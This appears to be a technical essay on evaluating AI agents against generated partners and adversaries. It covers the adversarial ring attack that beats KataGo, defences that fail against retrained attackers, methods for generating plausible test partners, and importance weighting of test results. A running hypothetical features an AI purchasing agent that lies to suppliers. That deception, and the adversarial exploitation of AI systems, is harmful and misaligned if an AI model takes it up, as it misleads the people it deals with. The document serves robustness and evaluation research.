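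Humans can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the opponent's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on a popular Go server. In the other game, the capture also worked, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other Go programs.

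Finding the attack took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and few suppliers would spend anything comparable to get a better price on soda. But a strong player needed only some game records to copy it. So before dismissing an exotic co-player because only a machine would behave that way, an evaluator should ask whether a person could learn the trick and would profit from it.

### Defences that stop only the old attacker

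In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The existing attacker then won none of 50 games against an updated network. By the 3/n formula, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and this limit applies only to the same attacker. After Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games.

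*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against such attacks. The first was used in later versions of KataGo, which were trained on more ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to test whether KataGo's weakness came from its convolutional network, which is better suited to local patterns. Each defence was still vulnerable to an attacker trained against it.

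| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All five attackers used some form of the ring. A sixth found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched further. A human expert reproduced several of the new attacks.

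The defences did help. The defender from the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had already met, and new attackers won less often when it searched more. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. But the program had to learn the many versions of the ring almost one at a time, even though they look much alike to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against.

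*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by the researchers behind the original attack, the network cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But those games came from an existing attacker, and earlier defences had also looked good against existing attackers. KataGo's public training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. Its announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient but mention no tests against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that a transformer solves the problem.

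Tseng and colleagues suggested training an agent against a population of opponents instead of mainly against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this kind in the fighting game Street Fighter. The resulting players were harder to exploit than a player trained only in the single-player game, but an opponent trained to exploit them eventually won more than half its games against every one.

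Results against ordinary opponents may not reveal such differences. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents that were almost evenly matched head-to-head scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The exact gap is uncertain because the researchers trained that opponent only once per defence.

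## How can generated partners be kept plausible?

The opponents that beat KataGo came from an unrestricted search for ways to make it lose. This works in Go because an opponent that makes KataGo lose is also winning. In games where the players share interests, the same search finds saboteurs. Several research groups have therefore kept the search but restricted which partners it can return. Depending on the method, a partner has to resemble known partners, behave rationally, be able to do the task, or have human reflexes and eyesight. These methods build the standard into the training, whereas Paglieri and colleagues generated personas first and then had language models judge their realism. Most of the training methods aim to produce a better focal agent, but an evaluator can use the same partners as tests.

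### Resemblance to known partners

One way to get believable partners is to train a model on recorded games. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for Overcooked with a two-part model called a variational autoencoder. The encoder compresses a player's style in a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z. The decoder uses z and the events so far in a new game to predict what a player with that style would do next. During training, the two parts learn to reproduce the recorded moves, while a penalty keeps the values of z close to a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). After training, one can draw a random z from that distribution and have the decoder play as a partner with that style. A z between those of two recorded players gives a blend of their styles.

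The recorded games can come from people or from simulated agents. If human games are scarce, Liang and colleagues train the model mostly on simulated ones, encode the few human games, average their z values and draw new partners from a normal distribution around that average. This steers the model towards human play, but the average can be unrepresentative. Suppose a single number describes a cook's style, and half of all people are at −2 and half at +2. The average is 0, so about 95% of the generated partners fall between the two groups, and many of them may not play like any real person.

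Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, turned this model into a search for difficult partners, which they call GOAT. They freeze the decoder, so that nothing in the search can change how a given z plays. A separate network, the adversary, takes a random z and changes it to a new value, z′. The decoder turns z′ into a partner, which plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the focal agent. The adversary's reward is

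regret = V(partner, partner) − V(partner, focal agent)

where V is the team's score. The partner's self-play score stands in for the best score anyone could get with it. Meanwhile, the focal agent learns to score better with the partners it is given, which forces the adversary to look elsewhere.

The adversary chooses a partner's style but not its individual moves, so it can't make the partner lose on purpose after a failed handshake unless the recorded players already did something similar. In the Overcooked experiments, those players were simulated agents that had been rewarded for varied behaviour. The model learned from 100,000 games played within that population, and people took part only in the final test.

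For that test, Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people through Prolific, an online platform. Each played six rounds, with GOAT's agent and agents from five earlier methods, in random order. In a kitchen where cooks can make either onion or tomato soup, GOAT's agent scored 38% higher with people than the best earlier agent. In a simpler kitchen, it beat three of the five, but its score did not differ significantly from that of an agent trained with Liang and colleagues' model (p = 0.35) or one trained directly with the simulated population (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues think all three were close to the best possible score there.

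The significance tests are hard to believe, however. In the harder kitchen, the p-value for the comparison with CoMeDi is about 10^−180. With 40 people, a t-test could give such a value only if the two averages were hundreds of standard deviations apart. The tests presumably treated many observations from the same games as independent. The 38% is more informative, but these tests don't establish its margin of error.

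Freezing the decoder doesn't by itself keep useless partners out. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimise the team's score instead of maximising regret, it chose partners such as one that stood still in a corner. The model could produce such partners because some of the simulated players it learned from had played poorly. Maximising regret steers the search away from such a partner because it also scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself. A frozen decoder also doesn't guarantee that partners will resemble the simulated players. A penalty discourages the adversary from straying far from the usual values of z, but the adversary can still reach values that random sampling would rarely produce, where the decoder has few training examples.

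A model of known partners also can't be expected to produce behaviour that is missing from the records. A model trained on years of ordinary Go games, for example, would not have learned the ring attack. Even if the model were a perfect copy of the world's cooks, the adversary's search would change how often each style appears. If the focal agent does worst with a style that one cook in a thousand has, random sampling would produce that style about once in a thousand draws, but the adversary would keep choosing it until the focal agent improved.

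### Rational with somebody

Lauffer and colleagues require each adversary to be a best response to at least one possible partner, a standard that doesn't depend on records. In one of their example games, the focal agent picks a row and its partner picks a column. The first number in each cell is the focal agent's payoff and the second is the partner's.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
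| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

An adversary that only minimises the focal agent's payoff plays E. The focal agent then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. The rationality rule excludes E, because C and D always give the partner a higher payoff. It allows C, the best response to A, and D, the best response to B.

If the focal agent always plays A, a rational adversary answers with D, and the focal agent gets 0. This failure is useful because the focal agent could have earned 2 by playing B. If it always plays B, the adversary switches to C, and the focal agent gets 1. Its best defence is to play A a quarter of the time and B otherwise. It then averages 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 against C and 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 against D. This guarantees it an average of 1.5 with any rational partner, compared with −1 if E is allowed. In a similar game where both players share one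 payoff, Lauffer and colleagues find that the focal agent does best by playing its two actions equally often, which guarantees it 0.5.

This is a weak form of rationality, because a partner's behaviour only has to make sense with some co-player, not necessarily the one it is playing with. A partner that answers A with D gets 0 when C would have given it 2, so it hurts itself to hurt the focal agent. It still passes, because D would be the right choice with someone who plays B.

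A program can't check an adversary against every possible partner, so Lauffer and colleagues enforce the rule indirectly, with a method called rational policy gradient. They give each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns only to maximise its own reward there. The manipulator learns to play so that an adversary adapted to it will do badly with the focal agent.

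In each round of training, the program copies the adversary. The copy takes one or more learning steps with the manipulator and then plays the focal agent. The program calculates how the manipulator's behaviour changed what the copy learned, and adjusts the manipulator in the direction that would have lowered the focal agent's score further. Finally, the real adversary takes a learning step with the manipulator. After training, the researchers discard the manipulators and keep the adversaries.

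Suppose the focal robot in the two-door warehouse always goes left. The manipulator can always go right, and the adversary will learn to do the same because going right with the manipulator earns 10. The adversary then scores 4 when paired with the focal robot. The manipulator can't use the same method to teach the adversary to drop crates, because dropping a crate never earns more than carrying it.

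Lauffer and colleagues compared three ways of generating a diverse pair of partners in a small Overcooked kitchen called Cramped Room:

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with the rationality rule | 240 | 240 |

By the usual measure, the first two methods had found very different conventions. But the videos showed their agents blocking the plate dispenser so that the other cook couldn't finish a dish. With the rationality rule, the two partners worked together perfectly. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little genuine diversity, and that cross-play scores collapse there only if agents have a reason to sabotage.

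An inflexible focal agent can still fail with a rational partner in the same kitchen. An agent trained only by self-play scores 240 with a copy of itself, but Lauffer and colleagues searched for a rational adversary and found one that cut the score to 4.6. The focal agent moves as if the two cooks will go around each other clockwise, but the adversary goes counterclockwise, and each ends up waiting for the other to move. Counterclockwise is a sensible way to move around a kitchen, so this failure is much better evidence of a weakness than one caused by a blocked plate dispenser.

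A good score against a rational adversary is weaker evidence, because the search for a harmful partner may have failed. In a game where two players earn up to 1 point by collecting coins of the same colour, an agent trained by self-play averaged 0.96 with a rational adversary that tried to minimise the agent's score, but 0.16 with one that tried to maximise the agent's regret. An evaluator who had run only the first search would have thought the agent robust. Lauffer and colleagues also have not proved that training always ends in a rational policy, and the rule made adversarial diversity about three times slower.

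The rule can also let a saboteur through. In the warehouse, the crate-dropper sabotages only robots that don't flash their light. With a copy of itself it scores 10, the highest possible score, so it is a best response to that copy and passes. Both robots flash in that pairing, so the sabotage never happens. In practice, Lauffer and colleagues also use a small part of each adversary's training to have it earn its normal reward with the partners it will later face. This should discourage such sabotage, but the rule's definition doesn't require it.

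### Able to do the job

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by requiring partners to be competent, meaning that somebody could reach a certain score with them. A competent partner doesn't have to play optimally, so a slow cook can qualify.

They start from regret, as GOAT does, but show that regret alone can favour bad partners. In one of their examples, a partner that plays X gives the team 5 points whatever the focal agent does. A partner that plays Y gives the team 1 point if the focal agent plays A and 0 if it plays B. If the focal agent always plays B, its regret is 0 with X and 1 with Y, so a search for high regret picks the partner that plays Y, even though the team can earn at most 1 point with that partner and always earns 5 with the other.

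To correct this, Wang, Nativi and colleagues add a reward for competence:

objective = regret + λ × best score anyone can get with the partner

X is now worth 0 + 5λ and Y is worth 1 + λ, so the search prefers X as soon as λ exceeds 0.25. They also prove a lower limit. If a partner maximises this objective, then the best score anyone can get with it is at least

λ/(λ + 1) × R_max + 1/(λ + 1) × R_min

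R_max is the highest score any team can reach, here 5, and R_min is the lowest score the focal agent could get with any partner, here 0. With λ = 1, the search can return only partners with which some teammate could score at least 2.5, and with λ = 4 this minimum rises to 4.

This still doesn't exclude the crate-dropper, which earns full marks with a copy of itself. Wang, Nativi and colleagues therefore measure regret and competence from every situation that arises in training, instead of only from the start of the game. Some of these situations come from games between the partner and the focal agent, and others from games between the partner and its own best response. The full objective is

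J = 2 × average regret + λ₁ × C₁ + λ₂ × C₂

C₁ is the best score anyone could still get with the partner, averaged over situations reached with the focal agent. C₂ is the same average over situations reached with the partner's best response.

Suppose the focal robot in the warehouse always goes left and never flashes. To keep the arithmetic simple, we count only the moment just after the lights, when the robots are about to choose a door.

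| Partner | Average regret | C₁ | C₂ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 6 | 10 | 10 | 12 + 10λ₁ + 10λ₂ |
| Crate-dropper | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10λ₂ |

Once the focal robot has failed to flash, the crate-dropper will drop the crate and nobody can score, so the regret and C₁ are both 0. If both robots have flashed, the crate-dropper goes left, as the focal robot would, so the regret is again 0. Now the partner that goes right wins for any choice of λ₁ and λ₂, whereas under adversarial diversity the crate-dropper always won.

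The ROTATE algorithm repeats two steps. It first trains a new partner, together with that partner's best response, to maximise J against the current focal agent. It then adds the partner to a collection and trains the focal agent with partners drawn uniformly at random from that collection. Old partners stay in the collection so that the focal agent doesn't forget how to deal with them. In an experiment without the collection, the agent did worse on every task but one.

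To test for sabotage, Wang, Nativi and colleagues built a five-round game in which two players score by making the same choice, and either can end the game for a one-point penalty. There are 341 possible histories before the game ends. Partners trained to maximise regret from the start of the game were almost certain to end it in more than a third of these, while ROTATE's partners almost never did.

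Wang, Nativi and colleagues then compared ROTATE with six other training methods in five Overcooked kitchens and an apple-collecting game. The agents played with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task, and ROTATE had the highest average on five of the six tasks. The exception was a kitchen in which each cook has everything needed to work alone. Training with partners that only minimised the score did best there. In another kitchen, medium values of λ₁ and λ₂ gave the best results, which suggests that a focal agent learns less from partners that are too helpful. In the apple game, more competent partners were always better.

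All the partners in this comparison were competent by design, so the test relies on the same assumption as the method. Wang, Nativi and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, saying they expect partners to act in good faith. It leaves out partners like the robot chef in their own example, which works in a narrow corridor and cooks well, but for safety stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. Nobody can finish a dish after that, so the robot is incompetent in that situation.

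They use the robot chef to argue that sabotage lies in the objective behind a behaviour, not in the behaviour itself. A designer who cared about safety or a search for regret could have produced this robot, but C₁ falls by the same amount in either case. An evaluator who uses ROTATE's partners will therefore tend to miss robots with safety stops, although a real kitchen might well have one.

### Human reflexes and eyesight

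If the focal agent will work with people, a partner that reacts within a hundredth of a second is implausible, even if its strategy is sensible. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give their artificial partners human limits instead of designing varied personalities for them. The paper uses Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The focal agent controls the main engine and the partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

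The limits come from research on human perception and movement. On average, a partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and needs 120 to 150 milliseconds after an action before it can start another. It also misses small changes, such as a change in speed below a threshold of roughly 7% to 11% of the last speed it noticed. Each of the 45 partners in the training pool has its own values within these ranges. All learn to maximise the game's normal score, so the differences between them come from their limits and from chance in training.

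In a pilot study, 20 people played ten rounds each, alone, as did 45 agents with these limits and 45 without. Simmons and colleagues described each player's style by 22 features, such as how long a key press lasts, and compared the groups with a measure called energy distance:

distance = 2 × (average gap between a person and an agent) − (average gap between two people) − (average gap between two agents)

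The two subtractions keep a group from seeming distant just because its members vary a lot. The distance to people was 4.12 for the agents with limits and 7.41 for those without. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, with 95% of the splits between 0.57 and 3.03. So the limits make the agents play more like people, but their play is still distinguishable from human play.

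Three ways of comparing single features each put the limited agents closer to people on 15 of the 22. On five features, all three put them further away. The table shows two features on which the limits brought the agents closer to people, followed by two of the five on which they did the opposite:

| | People | Agents with limits | Agents without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
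| Average length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Share of time with no thruster firing | 45% | 31% | 45% |

The limited agents also varied less than people, even though the researchers deliberately varied the limits. The standard deviation of the agents' main-engine presses was 49 milliseconds, compared with 171 for the human players. Simulated questionnaire respondents also vary less than real people.

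It is less clear whether such partners are better for training or testing. Focal agents trained with them scored 203.4 with new partners of the same kind and 266.6 with partners from three other methods. In the same comparison, scores fell from 277.9 to 242.9 for agents trained by population-based training and from 280.1 to 232.6 for those trained by fictitious co-play, two well-known methods. The human-limited partners are the hardest for every agent to play with, which lowers the first score for agents trained with them and can make the human limits look more helpful than they are. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents using only kinds of partners that neither had trained with, the differences from the two methods were −4.5 and +4.0 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

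A trial with people has not yet taken place, but Simmons and colleagues plan one in which 100 participants will play 20 rounds with each of four types of agent. It will also test whether an agent's scores with artificial partners predict its scores with people, as evaluators who use such partners usually assume.

Even if the trial succeeds, human limits constrain only how a partner sees and acts, not its aims or strategy. People can carry out the ring attack, for example, but human limits alone would not make a partner try it. And if the partners in deployment are programs, human reaction times are the wrong standard.

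### Four hard cases

The standards can be compared by applying them to the same partners. Imagine that the focal robot in the warehouse might work with any of these:

- A spiteful worker nods to each new colleague and drops the crate if the colleague doesn't nod back.
- A faulty robot freezes in the doorway if another robot comes too close.
- A hijacked robot follows an intruder's orders and takes certain crates to the wrong door, where nobody can recover them.
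- A robot from a new supplier always uses the right-hand door, while every robot seen so far has used the left.

| Partner | Resembles known partners | Rational with somebody | Competent in every situation | Within human limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful worker | Only if someone has recorded such workers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faulty robot | Only if the records include the fault | Yes, if a good partner can keep clear | No | Yes |
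| Hijacked robot | Only if the records include hijackings | Only by the intruder's goals | No | Only if it is slow enough |
| Robot that uses the right-hand door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is slow enough |

The spiteful worker behaves like the crate-dropper, except that the signal is a nod instead of a flash. This behaviour looks like an artefact when a search for incompatible partners produces it, but most people would recognise it as ordinary resentment in a person. He counts as rational because he works perfectly well with anyone who nods back, but as incompetent because nobody can deliver a crate with him once he has taken offence. Human limits don't exclude him, but Simmons and colleagues' method would be unlikely to produce him, because its partners learn only to score well. A partner can therefore meet a standard and still be missing from a method's pool.

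The faulty robot is a warehouse version of the robot chef. If it froze at random, however, freezing would be a poor response to any partner that could have finished the job, and the rationality rule would normally exclude it. The rule would then leave out a realistic partner, because real machines do freeze at random and a large warehouse will almost certainly have one that does.

Whether the hijacked robot counts as rational depends on whose payoff is used. Judged by deliveries, taking a crate to the wrong door is irrational with every partner, but it is rational for an intruder who wants to steal the crate. The methods of Lauffer and of Wang, Nativi and their colleagues use the payoffs the designer wrote for the game, so they would find this robot only if the designer had thought of the theft. A subtler intruder might have the robot deliver every crate and only copy the labels. That robot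 would be rational and competent by the game's payoffs, but nothing in those payoffs would lead a search to it.

The robot that uses the right-hand door is the reverse of the other cases, because only the resemblance requirement excludes it. Past records are a poor guide for a company about to buy from a new supplier. A search for rational or competent partners could find this robot before the company encounters it, as Lauffer and colleagues' search found the cook who moves counterclockwise.

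The right standard also depends on which failure the evaluator is looking for. Excluding incompetent partners makes sense in training, since a focal agent can't learn to deliver crates with a robot that always drops them. It makes less sense in a test for conduct failures. The supplier that refuses every deal is incompetent by any measure, but the purchasing agent lied to it more often than to any other supplier, and a test with only competent partners would have missed all of those lies.

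### Plausible is not the same as common

None of these standards measures how often the agent will meet a given kind of partner. Driving on the right is as rational and competent as driving on the left, but almost everyone in France does it and almost nobody in Britain does. Irrational partners, such as suppliers who walk away from a good contract in anger, can also be common.

The rationality rule can admit even the supplier that refuses every deal. If the buyer also refuses every deal, no response would earn the supplier anything, so refusing is as good as any other response. Because the rule accepts ties, it can count both traders as rational even though they will never trade.

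The generators don't show how common each kind of partner is, either. Lauffer and colleagues' search returns the rational partner that hurts the focal agent most. ROTATE draws from its collection with equal probability, so the share of each kind of partner depends on how many training rounds produced similar ones. Simmons and colleagues draw each partner's average delays uniformly from the human ranges, so the slowest partners are as common as those in the middle of the range. A model like Liang and colleagues' would provide some information about frequency if it were trained on a representative set of human games and sampled at random, but GOAT's search discards that information.

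Suppose the evaluator in the invented purchasing test removes incompetent partners, and this excludes only the supplier that refuses every deal. The agent lied in 85 of the remaining 800 episodes, so its equal-weight failure rate falls from 24.5% to 10.6%. The rate expected in real negotiations stays at about 1.1%, because the agent would almost never have met that supplier. The filtered pool therefore still overstates the real rate about ninefold, mostly because threateners make up a quarter of the pool but only one in 200 real suppliers.

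## How are test results reweighted toward the partners expected in deployment?

An evaluator who knows how common each kind of partner will be in deployment can correct this overstatement after the test with importance weighting. A result counts for more if that kind of partner is more common in deployment than in the test, and for less if it is rarer. The purchasing company can then test partners that make threats as often as it likes and still estimate how often the agent will lie in ordinary business.

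### From the test average to the deployment average

Write p(i) for partner i's share in deployment and q(i) for its share in the test. As before, U(i) is the agent's average result with partner i. The evaluator wants Σ p(i) × U(i). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(i) changes nothing, as long as q(i) isn't zero:

Σ p(i) × U(i) = Σ q(i) × [p(i)/q(i)] × U(i)

The left side is an average over the partners in deployment. The right side is an average over the partners in the test, with each result multiplied by p(i)/q(i), the importance ratio. So if episode k has the result u(k) and its partner has the ratio r(k), n test episodes give the estimate

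(1/n) × Σ r(k) × u(k)

In the invented negotiation test, each of the five types had 20% of the 1,000 episodes.

| Co-player | Share in deployment | Importance ratio | Lies in the test | Lies after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly haggler | 80% | 4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Hard bargainer | 17% | 0.85 | 4 | 3.40 |
| Promise-breaker | 2.5% | 0.125 | 20 | 2.50 |
| Threatener | 0.49% | 0.0245 | 60 | 1.47 |
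| Self-saboteur | 0.01% | 0.0005 | 160 | 0.08 |

The weighted lies add up to 11.45, or 1.15% of 1,000 episodes. The single lie to the friendly haggler counts for four, over a third of the total. Without it, the estimate would have been 0.75%, and a second such lie would have raised it to 1.55%.

This calculation works neatly because the evaluator fixed the number of episodes per type. If a program had picked each partner at random, the friendly haggler might have come up 220 times and the others 195 times each. The ratios would then add up to 1,075 instead of 1,000, and an agent that lied in every episode would get an estimated lie rate of 107.5%. The self-normalised estimate avoids this by dividing by the sum of the ratios instead of the number of episodes:

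Σ r(k) × u(k) / Σ r(k)

It cannot exceed 100%, and it needs only the partners' relative shares, for example that friendly hagglers are about five times as common as hard bargainers. But it is slightly biased in small samples.

### The cost in precision

Importance weighting can make an impossible estimation problem easy, but as Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns, it can also produce estimates with infinite variance. Five types with a largest ratio of 4 are safe from that, but the weighting still costs precision. If n(i) is the number of episodes with partner i, the standard error of the estimated lie rate is the square root of

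Σ p(i)² × U(i) × (1 − U(i)) / n(i)

which comes to 0.44 percentage points. Even this is a little optimistic, because it takes the friendly haggler's rate of 0.5% at face value. One lie in 200 episodes is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.8%, and in that case the agent would lie in 2.9% of all real negotiations.

A common way to express the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted episodes that would give about the same precision. The usual formula is

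(Σ r(k))² / Σ r(k)²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 3,348, or about 299. If all the ratios were equal, the formula would give 1,000, and if one episode had all the weight, it would give 1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that the effective sample size is close to n divided by the average squared ratio, so an evaluator who knows the shares can calculate it before running any episodes and use it to decide how many exotic types to include. With 20 types at 50 episodes each, and friendly hagglers still at 80% of real business, the effective sample size could not exceed 78.

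The formula is only an approximation, however. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) starts by comparing the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an estimate from episodes drawn directly from deployment. By that comparison, the 1,000 test episodes give the same variance as about 594 deployment episodes. The formula gives half as many because it doesn't use the results. The friendly haggler's episodes have the largest ratios, but the agent behaves the same way in nearly all of them, so they add less noise than the formula implies.

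*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a version, also due to Owen, that multiplies each ratio by the size of the result before applying the formula. If a lie counts as 1 and anything else as 0, only the lies enter the calculation, and the formula gives 6.8. For estimating the real lie rate, the 245 lies in the test are therefore about as informative as seven equally weighted ones.

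### Partners missing from the test

The test has to include every kind of partner that occurs in deployment and with which the agent might fail. This requirement is called the support condition. If q(i) is zero for a partner the agent will meet, the importance ratio has a zero denominator, and there is no test result to reweight. Omitting a partner does no harm if the agent never fails with it, but the evaluator can't know that without testing.

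The effective sample size can rise even when the tests leave out some types of partner. If the company tests only friendly hagglers and hard bargainers, with 500 episodes each, it rises from 299 to 703 because the remaining ratios are more even. But the company then has no data on how often the agent lies to the other suppliers, who make up 3% of its business. That rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the overall lie rate is between 0.74% and 3.74%, ignoring sampling error.

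A partner that is present but much too rare in the test causes a similar problem. Most runs will miss it and give too low an estimate, and the occasional run that includes it will give one far too high. One remedy is to draw part of the test from the deployment distribution. If half of the episodes come from there, no importance ratio can exceed 2.

### Estimating the ratio

With a fixed list of types, the evaluator sets q(i) and only has to estimate p(i), for example by sorting past negotiations into types and counting how many fall into each, though this leaves open how far to trust the counts.

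Even with perfect counts, reweighting corrects only the mix of partner types, not differences between test partners and real partners of the same type. Suppose the friendly haggler in the test never asks about rival offers, but a quarter of real friendly hagglers do, and the agent lies to 10% of those who ask. The true lie rate with friendly hagglers is then about 2.9% instead of 0.5%, and the overall rate is 3.0% instead of 1.1%. The ratio of 4 is still correct, but it multiplies a lie rate measured only with hagglers who never ask about rival offers.

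Types are also too coarse for a partner whose behaviour changes from one message to the next. In that case, the evaluator can calculate a ratio for the whole episode. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of all the moves in it. The focal agent follows the same policy in the test and in deployment, so the probabilities of its own moves cancel out, which leaves

r = product of P(move | situation) / Q(move | situation)

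taken over the partner's moves. P is the probability that a real partner would make the move in that situation, and Q is the probability that the test partner would.

Suppose a real supplier makes a threat in 1% of its replies and the test supplier in 20%. If the threat comes in the third reply and we stop counting there, the ratio is (0.99/0.8) × (0.99/0.8) × (0.01/0.2), or about 0.08. For ten replies without a threat, the ratio is 8.4. For forty, it is about 5,000, because two thirds of real negotiations of that length contain no threat, compared with one in 7,500 test negotiations. An evaluator who runs 1,000 test negotiations of forty replies will probably not see any without a threat.

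The ratios stay manageable if the test supplier behaves normally except at one moment, such as its first reply after the agent mentions a rival offer. Each episode's ratio is then 0.05 if the supplier makes a threat at that moment and about 1.24 if it doesn't, however long the negotiation lasts.

All this requires a model that gives the probability of each move. An evaluator who has only recordings of real and simulated partners can instead train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an episode a 20% chance of being real, the estimated ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This estimate is only as good as the classifier's probabilities, which are least reliable for the rare behaviour that matters most here.

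### Choosing which episodes to run

An evaluator who plans to reweight the results can also choose the number of episodes per type to make the estimate as precise as possible. The standard error is smallest when n(i) is proportional to

p(i) × √(U(i) × (1 − U(i)))

A type therefore gets more episodes if it is common or if the agent's behaviour with it is hard to predict. The self-saboteur's product is 0.0001 × 0.4, compared with 0.8 × 0.07 for the friendly haggler, so it gets less than half an episode out of 1,000.

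The best allocation is different if the company wants to estimate its expected loss rather than the lie rate. At the costs assumed earlier, $10,000 for a lie to a threatener and $100 for any other lie, the expected loss is $15.70 per negotiation. The table shows the standard error of each estimate under four allocations, in percentage points for the lie rate and in dollars per negotiation for the loss.

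| Allocation | Friendly haggler | Hard bargainer | Promise-breaker | Threatener | Self-saboteur | Error, lie rate | Error, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.44 | $1.65 |
| Best for the lie rate | 627 | 264 | 83 | 25 | 0 | 0.28 | $4.50 |
| Best for the loss | 181 | 76 | 24 | 719 | 0 | 0.52 | $0.99 |
| Half equal, half by deployment share | 500 | 185 | 113 | 102 | 100 | 0.32 | $2.24 |

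If it ran the same number of episodes with each supplier, the company would need about 2,350 in total to match the precision of the best allocation for estimating the lie rate. That allocation leaves out the self-saboteur, the supplier to whom the agent lies most often. This is sensible for the estimate, because even if the agent lied to every self-saboteur, the omission could change the lie rate by only 0.01 points. An evaluator who wants to discover how the agent misbehaves could instead run two episodes with the self-saboteur, nine with the threatener and 29 with the promise-breaker. For each supplier, this gives at least a 95% chance of catching a lie, but the 40 episodes together would be almost useless for estimating the overall lie rate.

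Evaluators therefore need separate pools for discovery and estimation. The half-and-half allocation is a reasonable compromise for types they already know about, but no allocation formula will reveal a type of supplier that nobody has listed.

The formula also depends on the failure rates the test is meant to measure, so the evaluator must first estimate them roughly in a pilot. If the pilot has 50 episodes with the friendly haggler, there is a 78% chance that the agent won't lie in any of them. The estimated U(i) is then zero, and the formula assigns no further episodes to the partner who makes up 80% of the business. Setting a minimum number of episodes for every common type prevents this.

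### Can a diverse pool be resampled to fit?

Paglieri and colleagues claim that one can "always" resample a pool with full coverage to match a target population. This claim relies on the same identity, because resampling means drawing personas with probabilities proportional to their importance ratios. It is mathematically correct for an unlimited supply of personas.

Their own best pool doesn't meet the condition, though, and no resampling can supply the 37% of the human distribution that it missed.

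Full coverage wouldn't guarantee enough variety either. A pool of 100 suppliers spread evenly over all possible behaviour might include only three friendly hagglers. To match the company's real business, those three would have to make up 80% of the test. The effective number of suppliers would then be about 4.7, and an oddity in one friendly haggler would affect more than a quarter of the test. Paglieri and colleagues can easily reduce this problem because their program can keep producing new personas, but they would need about 2,000 to reach an effective number of 100.

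The third difficulty is choosing what to match. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) resampled personas to fit the personality scores of more than a million people from 223 countries and regions. These people had chosen to take an English-language test online, so they were not a random sample of humanity. Resampling also helped less on questionnaires about related but different traits.

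*Synthia* (2025) built personas from social media data, matched them to the demographic make-up of survey respondents, and measured the distance between the two groups' answers, where zero means identical distributions. In two surveys, the distance was between 0.34 and 0.45, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for a human baseline. Matching age or education evidently doesn't make the answers match. The purchasing company would need to match how suppliers negotiate, and few companies have data on that for more than a handful of supplier types.

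### Dangerous traffic at chosen moments

Researchers on self-driving cars have taken importance weighting furthest. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) set out to estimate how often an automated car would crash on a highway. A realistic simulation needs millions of miles to produce a reliable estimate, because almost every mile is uneventful. Filling the simulation with reckless drivers makes crashes frequent, but the resulting crash rate is a poor estimate of the rate on real roads.

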